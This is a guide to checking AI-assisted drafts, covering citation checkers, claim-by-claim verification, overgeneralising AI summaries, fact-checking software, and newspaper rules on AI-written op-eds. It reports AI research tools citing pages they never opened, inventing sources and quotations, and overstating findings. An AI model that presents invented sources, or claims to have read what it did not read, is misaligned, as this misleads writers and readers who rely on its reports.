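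| Tool | Fakes caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit (their own) | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% |

At CiteAudit's rates, the editor's list of 40 would produce about four flags, two of them correct, which is a manageable number to check. But CiteAudit's developers also designed the test that produced those rates. Li, Lin and Ma likewise designed the test in which their checker caught nearly all the altered references. Neither result shows how well these tools would do on an unfamiliar set of references, or on an appeal that cites charities and newspapers.

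Clean test data can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Shi, Sun and colleagues ran a second test in which the genuine references were official database entries. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of those 3,586 references, but it had wrongly flagged nearly half of the genuine references from real documents.

In Li, Lin and Ma's test, GPTZero caught 67% of the altered references and wrongly flagged 37% of the genuine ones. But GPTZero's chief technology officer told Naddaf and Quill that the company had screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and flagged 9,000, or about 1.3%, for people to check. At the error rate in the test, it would have flagged far more, so the company presumably used a stricter threshold or filtered the results before passing them on. A buyer should ask which setting an accuracy figure refers to.

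Vendors often report how many fabricated references their checkers catch, but not how many genuine ones they wrongly flag. On Product Hunt, AccuraCite's makers claim that it caught 99.4% of fabricated references in an independent benchmark of 933 citations. They don't mention how many genuine references it flagged, and a program that flagged everything would catch 100% of the fakes. Academic tests can have the same gap. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses a benchmark of 100 known fakes, which can't measure how often the tool flags genuine references.

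Asking a chatbot whether references are real is riskier than it seems. Shi, Sun and colleagues looked into the poor results of the models they tested and found that chatbots don't reliably search the web, even when told to. Those models are no longer the newest, but a writer can easily take the precaution of asking for a link to the page where the assistant found each work and then opening it. Without a page to open, the assistant's assurance that a source exists is very weak evidence.

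### Settling the flagged references

For a feature on invented references, Nature's reporters used a simple routine that works for almost any source. They opened the link or DOI, searched the web if that failed, and then looked through the archives of the journal named in the reference. They used this routine on the 100 publications that a commercial tool from Grounded AI had ranked as most suspicious out of more than 4,000. Of the 100, 65 had at least one invalid reference, and in 22 the suspect references were genuine. The other 13 remained unclear, in some cases because the references were to regional journals in other languages.

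Looking in the archive can settle a case that a search engine can't. One suspicious reference in Denny and colleagues' study gave a page range starting at 974 in a conference volume, but no paper in that volume starts on that page. The study's strict test for a hallucinated reference required a false detail of this kind, and only 30 of its 464 candidates met it.

Such a high standard is right for a journal that may accuse an author of fabrication, but someone checking their own pitch doesn't have to prove fabrication. If they can't find a source after a reasonable search, they can't check what it says, so they should replace it or remove the claim that depends on it. An editor checking someone else's op-ed can ask the writer for a link or a copy, which often takes less time than another search and lets a writer with an obscure but genuine source produce it.

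The draft gives no title, author or link for the 2023 report, so the owner of Crumb would have little to search with. The owner could look for the Northfield Food Institute's website and check its publications for that year. If the institute has no website, or the site lists no report on bakery waste, an email to the institute or one more search might still find the report, but the sentence should stay out of the pitch until it is found.

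## Checking numbers, quotations and results against their sources

A cited report can exist and cover the right subject without containing what the draft attributes to it. Onweller and colleagues found this was common in AI-written reports. Someone who only checks that a link opens to a page about the right subject would miss most of the unsupported claims.

### Going claim by claim

1. List every checkable claim in the draft, with or without a citation. This includes numbers, dates, names, quotations, results, and comparisons such as "more than" or "the first".
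2. Find the exact passage in the source that each claim depends on, and copy it next to the claim.
3. Compare the claim with the passage for number, unit, population, date and strength of conclusion.
4. Recompute every derived figure, such as a percentage, a total or an average.
5. Keep the claim, correct it to match the passage, or delete it.

One sentence often contains several claims. "More than 200 pupils in London completed the course in 2024" has a count, a place, an outcome and a year, and the sentence is wrong if any of them is wrong. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used the same rule to label sentences from AI-written research reports.

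A draft can copy a number correctly and still misreport its source. It may describe a survey of charities with paid staff as a survey of "charities". A report published in 2024 may rely on data from 2019, and the date of the data is usually the one that matters. A draft can also add "proves" or "causes" to a finding that two things only occurred together.

Correcting a claim means changing it to fit the source. Looking for another source that supports the original claim is riskier, especially with an AI assistant's help, because the assistant may invent one.

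### A worked example

The charity in this example is fictional. Its notes on a tutoring programme contain these facts: 212 pupils enrolled and 140 finished, the average score rose from 61 to 66, the programme ran in one school, and there was no comparison group of similar pupils without tutoring. The charity asks an assistant for a paragraph for its fundraising appeal and gets this:

> More than 200 pupils completed our tutoring programme, and their scores rose 23%. Schools nationwide are seeing the difference. According to a 2021 study, every £1 spent on tutoring brings a fourfold return.

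| Claim in the draft | In the notes | Check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200 pupils completed | 212 enrolled, 140 finished | 140 ÷ 212 = 66% finished | Correct |
| Scores rose 23% | Average rose from 61 to 66 | 66 − 61 = 5 points; 5 ÷ 61 = 8.2% | Correct |
| Schools nationwide | One school | One school is not "nationwide" | Correct |
| A study found a fourfold return | Nothing | No title, author or link, and a search finds no such study | Delete |

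"More than 200" is based on a real number, but the sentence attaches it to the wrong word. A hurried checker who scanned the notes for a number above 200 would find 212 and approve the sentence.

A 23% rise would have taken the average from 61 to 75. The checker only needs to establish that the 23% doesn't match the notes, not where it came from. "5 points" is also better than "8.2%", because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the test added 100 to everyone's score, the same improvement would take the average from 161 to 166, a rise of only 3.1%. "Scores rose 5%" would be wrong on either scale.

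A less obvious problem is that the two averages may cover different pupils. Suppose 61 was the average for all 212 pupils at the start, and 66 was the average for the 140 who stayed to the end. If the 72 who left had started with an average of about 51, the other 140 would have started with an average of about 66, so their average would not have improved. The notes don't specify which pupils each average covers, so someone has to ask.

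If they do, the corrected paragraph could read:

> At one school, 212 pupils enrolled in our tutoring programme and 140 of them (66%) finished it. The average score of those who finished rose from 61 to 66 points. We had no comparison group, so we can't say how much of the rise was due to the tutoring.

If the averages cover different pupils, or nobody knows whether they do, the sentence about scores and the one after it should be cut. The paragraph also contains the number 66 twice, once as a percentage and once as a score, and an editor could easily confuse the two later.

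### When a summary widens a finding

The strength of a conclusion is harder to check than a number, and AI summaries of research often misstate it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

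They looked for three ways a summary could broaden a result: dropping the limits on who or what the result applied to, moving it from the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation. Two experts coded the texts, and a third researcher, who didn't know where each text came from, coded 100 of them with good agreement.

One source reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It omitted the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added the word "safe".

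This table gives the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained a broad conclusion when the abstract had none:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. Perhaps the models don't treat a broader conclusion as an inaccuracy. A more specific instruction, such as one to keep the past tense and state who took part, may work better. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend past-tense summaries but didn't test an instruction to write them.

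Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical newsletter, NEJM Journal Watch. The AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. That figure (4.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.06 to 7.70) is a ratio of odds, so a draft that reported it as "five times as many" summaries would overstate the result. The results for abstracts show how far an odds ratio can differ from a ratio of counts. LLaMA 3.3's summaries had 39 times the odds of containing broad generalisations that the abstracts had. But 89 of its 100 summaries contained them after a plain request, compared with 20 of the 100 medical abstracts, which is about four and a half times as many.

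Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, advises some scepticism about these results, noting that they depend on a very specific definition of overgeneralising. The definition is strict. One published example is a DeepSeek summary that changed "was associated" to "is associated" and kept the patients, the comparison and the outcome. Many editors would accept that change. The study also didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader wording, so its percentages measure departures from the original, only some of which would mislead a reader.

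Nobody appears to have rerun the same test on current models. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) examined how people and chatbots interpret broad statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". The researchers asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek to rate 18 research conclusions, worded in different ways. Laypeople thought the broad statements applied more widely and were more credible than most scientists did, and the chatbots rated them higher still. If a draft drops the qualifiers, the public may therefore apply the finding more widely than the scientists intended.

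*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest later test. It covers seven systems that search the web and write cited reports. For each main conclusion, one AI model gathered support from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A third model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more, meaning materially overstated, ranged from 27% for GPT Sol 5.6 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

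Some of the overstatements combined separate findings into a result that nobody had tested. Others dropped the conditions under which a result held, or used phrases such as "definitively proves". Asking which of two approaches was more promising tended to make the problem worse, because the system had to justify a choice. Someone who asks for a summary showing why their method beats a rival's is making a similar request.

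The systems had often not read what they cited. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, so both were working mostly from search results. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave these two models the full documents, instructions to match their conclusions to the evidence, or both. These are the shares of conclusions that were materially overstated:

| What the model had | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
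|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The percentages are uncertain because a human rater agreed with only 62% of the AI judge's verdicts that a conclusion was materially overstated. Comparisons between rows are more reliable because the same judge scored them all. They suggest that it helps to paste in the whole paper and ask the assistant to keep the paper's limitations. Even then, between an eighth and a quarter of the main conclusions were too strong, so a person still has to check them against the paper, including its stated limitations.

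### Quotations

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times published a fabricated quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party. According to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the paper's Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, quoted him as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats", supposedly in a speech in March. The article appeared on page A7 and stayed online unchanged until 1 May, when the Times replaced the passage with real quotations from a speech he gave in April.

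According to the editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), the remark was an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation", and the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. The editors add that Poilievre did not call such politicians "turncoats" in the April speech.

A fair summary of someone's views becomes a false quotation when it is put in quotation marks, because the marks mean that the person used those exact words. Such errors are hard to notice, since an editor has little reason to doubt a remark that fits what a politician is known to think.

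To check a quotation, the writer should find a recording, a transcript or the original publication and search it for a distinctive word. Searching the March speech for "turncoats" would probably have been enough here. The writer should also confirm the speaker, date and occasion, and read the surrounding sentences, since a genuine quotation can lose its meaning without them.

An ordinary text search is a more reliable way to check wording against a source than asking an assistant to copy out the passage. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) asked openly available models to copy out the passages that supported or contradicted claims in Czech and Slovak. The models often failed to reproduce the text word for word, and a large model did worse than a much smaller one.

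Some quotations have no public source. If a pitch for Crumb quotes a head baker in Leeds, the owner has to confirm the wording with the baker, preferably in writing. If nobody can confirm it, the pitch can't present it as a direct quotation, and can paraphrase it only if there is evidence that the baker holds that view.

### How automated claim checking works

Software can do part of this work. It usually splits the text into separate claims, retrieves evidence for each one, and uses a language model to classify whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or isn't enough to decide. For the tutoring draft, it might pick out "more than 200 pupils completed the programme", find the line about 212 enrolments and 140 completions, and label the claim contradicted. It should label the fourfold return "not enough information", because the notes contain nothing about it.

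*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that splitting the same text into different numbers of claims changes its accuracy score. If one of a sentence's four parts is false, a program that treats the sentence as a single claim will score it 0%, while one that splits it into four will score it 75%. This makes accuracy scores from different products hard to compare, and a text can score high even when its most important claim is false.

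Automated fact-checking systems seem to have more trouble finding the right evidence than judging claims against it. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested a range of systems on four sets of claims, from biomedical findings to social media posts about climate. When they replaced the evidence the systems had found with passages that people had marked as relevant, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. On the climate posts, the language models were less accurate with retrieved evidence than with no evidence.

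Performance on one subject was also a poor guide to performance on another. The system that did best on the biomedical claims scored 0.70 out of 1 on them but 0.31 on the climate posts. Most of the models were fairly old and small, so current ones should do better. The lesson about retrieval is still useful to anyone who has the source, because they can give it to the checker and skip the search.

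It's better to give the model the relevant pages than an entire long report. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that fact-checking accuracy depends on how much text the model has to process and where in that text the evidence is.

Comparing a claim only with its cited source doesn't show whether the source is right. Huang and colleagues point out that the source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so their checker searches the wider literature. For the tutoring charity, checking against the notes comes first, because a literature search wouldn't show how many of its pupils finished.

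### How often the software agrees with people

Published figures for agreement vary widely, partly because the tasks differ. The software that rated claims for Hackenburg and colleagues agreed well with professional fact-checkers. *CAAFC* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.946 between AI verdicts and the majority view of three postgraduate volunteers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But this comparison used only claims on which the AI models were unanimous, so it left out the claims most likely to cause disagreement.

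Agreement is lower on whether a conclusion is too strong. In the study by Singha Roy and colleagues, the AI judge gave the same score as a human rater for 56% of 73 claims and came within one point for 93%. Two human raters agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 58% and 96%. Careful people differ on this question too often for any checker to be expected to settle it.

Human checkers also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from AI reports in their own fields. A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers, most containing a planted error. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of these right, even though they knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They then reviewed verdicts and evidence from a series of increasingly capable AI checkers, and after four rounds their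 accuracy had risen to 90.9%. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the claims again.

The wording of the instructions also matters. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o picked the better of two long factual answers. It agreed with the reference labels 63% of the time with one set-up and 78% with another that differed only in the prompt and in how the software read the reply. AI checkers with external tools agreed with those labels more often than human annotators did. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that AI fact-checking was weaker in under-represented languages, and weaker on factual statements in general.

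The results from Huang and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that software finds a passage for each claim, along with any evidence against it, and a person opens the source and decides whether it supports the claim. An editor who reads only the software's verdicts loses most of the benefit. A "supported" label is also worth rechecking when the claim contains a strong word, because the passage may support only part of the claim.

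### Why "are you sure?" is a weak check

The quickest check is to ask the assistant that wrote the draft whether its figures are right, but if the assistant has no source to consult, its answer can only come from the same learned patterns that produced the figures.

Models also tend to overlook their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in text that appeared to come from someone else. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in someone else's. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%.

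According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the average covers 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. The tests included sets of maths problems, where a model can find a mistake by redoing the calculation. Adding "Wait" might therefore help with the tutoring charity's 23%, since 61 and 66 are in the notes, but it can't help with the fourfold return, because there is nothing to recalculate.

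Plausible errors are the hardest to catch. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model assessing wrong answers changed them 99% of the time when they were unrelated to the question, but only 75% of the time when they were close to plausible. When the judgment was difficult, it leaned towards accepting the answer. An invented figure in a pitch is nearly always plausible, because the writer would already have noticed an implausible one.

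Checking in a fresh conversation is better, as the experiment by Wei and colleagues with AI prosecutors also suggested, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. The charity could paste the notes and the draft into a new conversation and ask the assistant to quote the line in the notes that supports each claim, or write "none" if there isn't one. It could also ask which lines count against each claim. Someone would then compare each quoted line with the original notes, since the assistant may have copied it wrongly, and redo the two sums on a calculator.

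## What newspapers ask of AI-assisted opinion pieces

Suppose the owner of Crumb now writes an op-ed, an opinion piece by someone outside a newspaper's staff, urging the city to help bakeries donate unsold bread. Many editors will want to know whether AI wrote any of it, but fewer will ask for the source of every number. Whether an op-ed follows a paper's rules on AI is a separate question from whether its figures are accurate or invented.

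### The rules a contributor meets

The New York Times has one of the strictest policies. Dupré's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers* quotes the version the paper sent to freelancers in May 2026. Freelancers may use generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce new text or images) for "high-level" brainstorming, but not to draft, edit, improve or rephrase any part of a piece. According to the memo, which Pugliese reproduces in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, the policy covers both the newsroom and the opinion section. The paper's help page for guest essay submissions doesn't mention AI, so a contributor who reads only that page would miss the ban.

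Freelancers also may not submit anything they have put into a generative AI tool. Taken literally, this rule prevents a Times contributor from using a chatbot to compare a draft with its notes, as the tutoring charity could. The contributor would have to compare them by hand or with an ordinary text search.

The memo followed several embarrassments. One contributor had used chatbots to plan and edit a personal essay. Another had used AI to produce a heavily plagiarised book review, and the Times stopped working with that writer. The fabricated Poilievre quotation had come to light a week before the memo, but it appeared under a staff reporter's name, and the Times has separate AI guidelines for staff.

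The Washington Post makes guest writers confirm that their submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software", according to Albergotti's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026). "Editing software" could cover an ordinary grammar checker.

The Financial Times's *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) by default bars generative AI from writing article text. A contributor who wants an exception needs approval from an editorial panel, which considers how the writer will ensure accuracy and what the paper will tell readers. The code's definition of generative AI includes software that summarises or transforms existing text, so using a chatbot to shorten one's own draft counts.

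The Wall Street Journal's opinion section has different AI rules for staff and outside contributors. Its editor, Paul Gigot, explained them in a column that *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) quotes at length. Staff may not let AI draft a column or editorial. Outside contributors may use it, and *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Dupré, 2026) reports that they don't have to disclose it.

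Smaller publications differ just as much. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Opinion submission guidelines* exclude anything written with the help of a language model, and the Amsterdam News rejects submissions that use generative AI. Education Week's *Opinion Submission Guidelines* allow generative AI for writing or research if the author tells the editors beforehand. The Washington Examiner (2026) has no AI rule in its guidelines. *War on the Rocks*, a site for defence commentary, accepts AI only for proofreading. Its *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting* say that the editors reject at least two articles a day because AI wrote them.

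Deseret News' *Submit a letter to the editor or op-ed* is unusual in warning contributors that AI can present invented information as fact. The Utah paper won't accept a piece with even a few AI-generated sentences. But it tells anyone who uses AI as a "drafting resource" to link every fact, quotation and citation to a credible source. Presumably contributors may use AI for research or structure as long as a person writes all the sentences.

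| Publication | AI use by outside writers | Disclosure | Checking facts | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Brainstorming only | No disclosure option in the quoted policy | Writer lists a source for each factual assertion, and the paper checks | Has stopped working with a writer |
| Washington Post | None | Writer confirms that there was none | Not covered by the quoted rule | No comment on pieces that a detector flagged |
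| Wall Street Journal | Allowed | Not required | Not covered by Gigot's statements | Found no breach in the Druckenmiller case |
| Financial Times | None without a panel's approval | To readers, if the panel approves | Two sources for contentious allegations | Note on the article; the code also allows disciplinary action |
| Deseret News | Research and brainstorming, but no AI sentences | No disclosure option | Writer links all facts, quotations and citations | Rejects the piece |
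| Philadelphia Inquirer | None | No disclosure option | Writer adds links, and editors check | Rejects the piece |
| War on the Rocks | Proofreading only | No disclosure option | Writer links factual statements, and editors check | Rejects the piece |

### The dispute of August 2026

Two op-eds published less than two weeks apart tested these rules. In mid-August, the Financial Times ran a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann criticising American tariffs. Readers complained in the comments that it sounded like AI. Three days after publication, the paper put a note at the top, which Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor's Anti-Trump Article* reproduces. The paper explained that AI had condensed a longer draft before Hausmann submitted it, and that its code "specifically prohibits the use of AI in the writing process". The 2024 code does allow exceptions,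 so the paper has either tightened the code since then or simplified the rule in its note.

On 24 August the Wall Street Journal published "Let the Bond Market Speak" by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller. The piece criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Druckenmiller had once mentored, for intervening to hold down interest rates on government bonds. It first got wide attention on Wall Street for its argument. Readers then began pointing out phrases typical of chatbots, such as "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management", and posting results from the AI detector Pangram.

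The next day a reporter asked Druckenmiller about it, and *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, published by NOTUS, reported his answer. Druckenmiller said "of course I used AI" and compared it to using a calculator for maths. He denied that AI had written the whole piece and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. He didn't see why it mattered, since his name was on the piece and the message was his.

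Gigot agreed. In a statement he called AI "a fact of modern life" and said the test was whether a piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that the Journal added no disclosure even after Druckenmiller confirmed using AI, and said he had broken none of its policies. Gigot also dismissed the critics as "media hall monitors", though some of them worked at the Journal. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that the staff union and members of the newsroom, which has its own AI policy, were worried about the precedent.

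Much of the criticism was about disclosure. The investor Jason Calacanis called it "unforgivable" not to disclose AI use in the first sentence. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told Nover that readers want to know whether a person or a chatbot wrote what they are reading. Gigot doubted that a disclosure rule would work, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima's summary of his column. He asked whether editors would have to question every contributor about exactly how they had used a chatbot.

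The phrase "used AI" could mean anything from fixing commas to writing the whole piece. But Education Week relies on writers to disclose AI use before submitting, and its editors can then ask for details. The harder problem is that any such rule depends on the writer's honesty.

Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, then asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers whether they would follow the Journal. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that none of those who replied would. The Los Angeles Times allows AI for research but not for generating text. USA Today allows it only for basic spelling and grammar checks. The Chicago Tribune's editor wanted opinions "crafted and honed by humans".

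Abu-Fadel doesn't give the number of replies, and an editor who quietly accepts AI-written pieces had little reason to answer. The survey is good evidence that the Journal's public position is unusual, but weaker evidence of what the 24 papers print. Abu-Fadel's article itself ends with a disclosure that AI drafted it and human editors revised it.

### Is an assistant like a ghostwriter?

Gigot's main defence was that politicians and chief executives have always had help with their writing. Many employ speechwriters or hire a firm, and he asked how different that is from using AI to streamline an essay. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) also notes that junior staff and public relations firms have long written op-eds for prominent people. Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcast host quoted by Nover, thought the only lasting question would be whether the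 writing is good.

Even some people who dislike AI writing take its comparison with ghostwriting seriously. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, cites the journalist Richard Tofel's view that the two are similar, but concludes that papers should insist on original writing or tell readers who wrote the piece. Helen Jung of The Oregonian told Nieman Lab that it would be hard to forbid ordinary contributors from polishing their writing with AI while papers publish op-eds that communications staff wrote for executives. She would still refuse a piece if AI had generated the draft or the argument. *War on the Rocks* avoids this inconsistency by also refusing submissions from public relations firms.

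Spiers, in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed*, rejects the comparison. She writes for the Times under a contract that forbids any use of AI in her columns. She argues that a human editor helps a writer sharpen an argument, while a chatbot makes things up and drifts towards clichés and the consensus view. She also thinks that finding the words is part of working out the argument, so a writer who hands over the writing also gives up some of the thinking. Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop* makes a related objection to Druckenmiller's analogy, that a calculator does a sum but doesn't choose the assumptions in a financial model.

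Spiers's point about thinking seems right, but it applies to ghostwriting too. An executive who signs an essay that a staff member wrote has also skipped the work of finding the words. If that is acceptable, it's hard to see why the same executive should be disgraced for using a chatbot.

Dhawan (2026) also objects on grounds of fairness, arguing in *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire* that the same conduct can end the career of someone less famous. Axios, in *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex*, contrasts Druckenmiller's treatment with Hausmann's, although the two men wrote for papers with different rules. Gigot's test does favour the famous, because it depends partly on the author's standing.

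The comparison with ghostwriters is weakest for figures. An editor who doubts a number can ask a ghostwriter where it came from, and the ghostwriter can produce the report or admit that there isn't one. A chatbot asked the same question may invent a source. The person who signs the piece can vouch for an opinion by holding it, but believing a figure like 23.4% doesn't make it true. An op-ed full of invented figures could pass Gigot's test if its author believed the argument.

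The disputes over Druckenmiller's piece and Hausmann's column were about who wrote the sentences. Neither NOTUS nor Axios reports a wrong figure in Druckenmiller's piece, and the Financial Times's note on Hausmann's column mentions no factual error.

### What an AI-text detector's score means

Pangram, the *AI-text detector* in most of these stories, uses its own AI models to analyse the wording. A score of 70% means that it attributes 70% of the text to AI, not that there is a 70% chance the author used AI. Pangram labels a piece as AI when the score is above 80%.

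Druckenmiller's op-ed scored 100% on the detector, though he said AI hadn't written the whole thing. Both the score and his account could be nearly right. If he supplied the argument, rejected many suggestions and kept the chatbot's wording in most sentences, the finished text might still score 100%. The detector analyzes only the text, so it can't establish who had the ideas.

Albergotti ran Pangram on 310 guest pieces that the Times, the Post and the Journal published over a month. Pangram labelled 10 as AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written, about 16% in all. Russell and colleagues flagged 4.5% of the same papers' opinion pieces in mid-2025, but they didn't limit their count to guest pieces.

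Of the 50 flagged pieces, 17 were in the Post and 12 in the Times, which leaves 21 for the Journal. If the flags are right, more than half of the AI-assisted pieces appeared in papers that forbid them. Albergotti doesn't give the number of guest pieces in each paper, so we can't tell from these counts whether the bans reduce AI use.

A Pangram spokesperson put the detector's false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly attributes to AI, at 0.01%, or one in 10,000. At that rate, the expected number of false positives among 310 human-written pieces is about 0.03. The true rate would have to be around 3%, roughly 300 times the company's figure, for all ten pieces labeled AI to be mistakes. Even if it were 30 times the company's figure, only about one of the ten would be a mistake. Albergotti doesn't report an error rate for the "partly AI" label, which may be different.

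Independent evidence also puts Pangram ahead of other AI detectors. University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* mentions an earlier comparison in which Jenna Russell, who later led the newspaper study, found Pangram the most effective. Some of her co-authors on the newspaper study work for Pangram, though, so tests by people with no connection to the company are stronger evidence.

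Other detectors can be much worse. Futurism warns that many, especially free ones, are notoriously unreliable, and mentions one that rated a passage of *Frankenstein* as 100% AI-generated. An editor who receives a screenshot of a detector's result should first find out which detector produced it.

Detectors also miss AI text, and Albergotti gives no figure for how often Pangram does. Megan Schrader of the Denver Post, which screens submissions with Grammarly's detector, told Nieman Lab she was certain the paper had unknowingly published AI-written material. Some of the 260 pieces that Pangram passed may therefore contain AI text.

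### When a contributor disputes the result

Pangram classified an entire August essay in the Washington Post as AI-generated. Its author, Dartmouth's provost Santiago Schnell, told Albergotti that the essay came from his own thinking, that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar, and that the Post had then edited it several times. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him.

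Stanford research has suggested that some detectors mistakenly flag non-native speakers' work, which can happen even when the average error rate is low. If non-native speakers wrote 1% of the texts in a test and every false positive fell on them, an overall false positive rate of 0.01% would mean a rate of 1% for that group. To answer Schnell's concern, Pangram would need to give separate figures for non-native writers.

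The score matters less in this case because refining arguments with ChatGPT appears to break the Post's rule, however much of the wording came from the software. The Post didn't comment on the flagged pieces.

The other dispute is harder to resolve. In November 2026 the Times published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert against cutting off relatives over politics, and Pangram attributed more than 70% of it to AI. Alpert told Dupré (2026, *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*) that he had written it himself, using only automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. Dupré ran several of his other recent articles through Pangram, which attributed over 90% of their text to AI but rated his articles from the 2010s as entirely human. Alpert said he hadn't used AI for the recent articles either and that his style had changed over the years.

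Several flagged articles are weaker evidence than they seem because they aren't independent. If something in a writer's current style causes a false positive, it will cause one every time. The older articles show that Pangram doesn't flag everything Alpert writes, which counts somewhat against that explanation, but Alpert's style may have changed since, so a detector alone can't settle a case like this.

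Alpert asked whether writers will now have to document how they work in case someone accuses them. That may be sensible for an honest writer, because dated drafts and notes are better evidence than a denial and also help trace figures. An editor can ask for drafts before drawing a conclusion from an AI-detection score.

### Why neither a ban nor a detector finds a false number

Suppose Crumb's owner asks a chatbot how much bread bakeries waste, gets an invented figure of 23.4%, and writes the sentence citing it without AI. The Los Angeles Times and Deseret News both allow AI for research, so this needn't break their rules on authorship. Pangram would probably rate the sentence as human despite the invented figure, because a human wrote it.

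Suppose the owner writes a sentence about the four-bakery trial and has a chatbot tidy its grammar. The Times and the Inquirer would reject the sentence, and a detector might flag it, even though it is accurate.

A ban on AI text probably prevents some invented figures, because a chatbot has fewer chances to add them if it doesn't draft the piece. A detector's flag can also be a reason to check a piece more carefully. Russell and colleagues found hallucinated claims far more often in news articles labelled as AI than in those labelled as human, though both kinds contained some. If an editor simply rejects every flagged piece and accepts the rest, the figures in the accepted pieces remain unchecked.

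### Papers that ask for a source for each fact

Some publications have a procedure that can catch an invented figure. *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays* tells writers to include sources for key assertions when they submit. If the newspaper accepts the essay, the writer must also supply an annotated copy that lists the sources for every factual assertion.

The paper then checks the facts against those sources and doesn't publish any it can't verify. It checks simple facts, such as a median income or the date of a law, and broader claims that may need qualifying, such as that a country is among the most corrupt in the world. It prefers a research paper to a news article about the research. It also considers whether the method behind a statistic is sound and whether the writer has presented the data in a balanced way, which could catch cherry-picked figures as well as invented ones.

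For three sentences in an op-ed by Crumb's owner, the process might go like this:

| Sentence | Source the owner lists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waste fell in three of the four bakeries that tried Crumb for a month. | Notes from the trial | Stays if the notes support it |
| Independent bakeries throw away 23.4% of what they bake. | None found | Comes out |
| No food business wastes more than a bakery. | A news article about one supermarket chain | Needs a study comparing food businesses, or a narrower claim |

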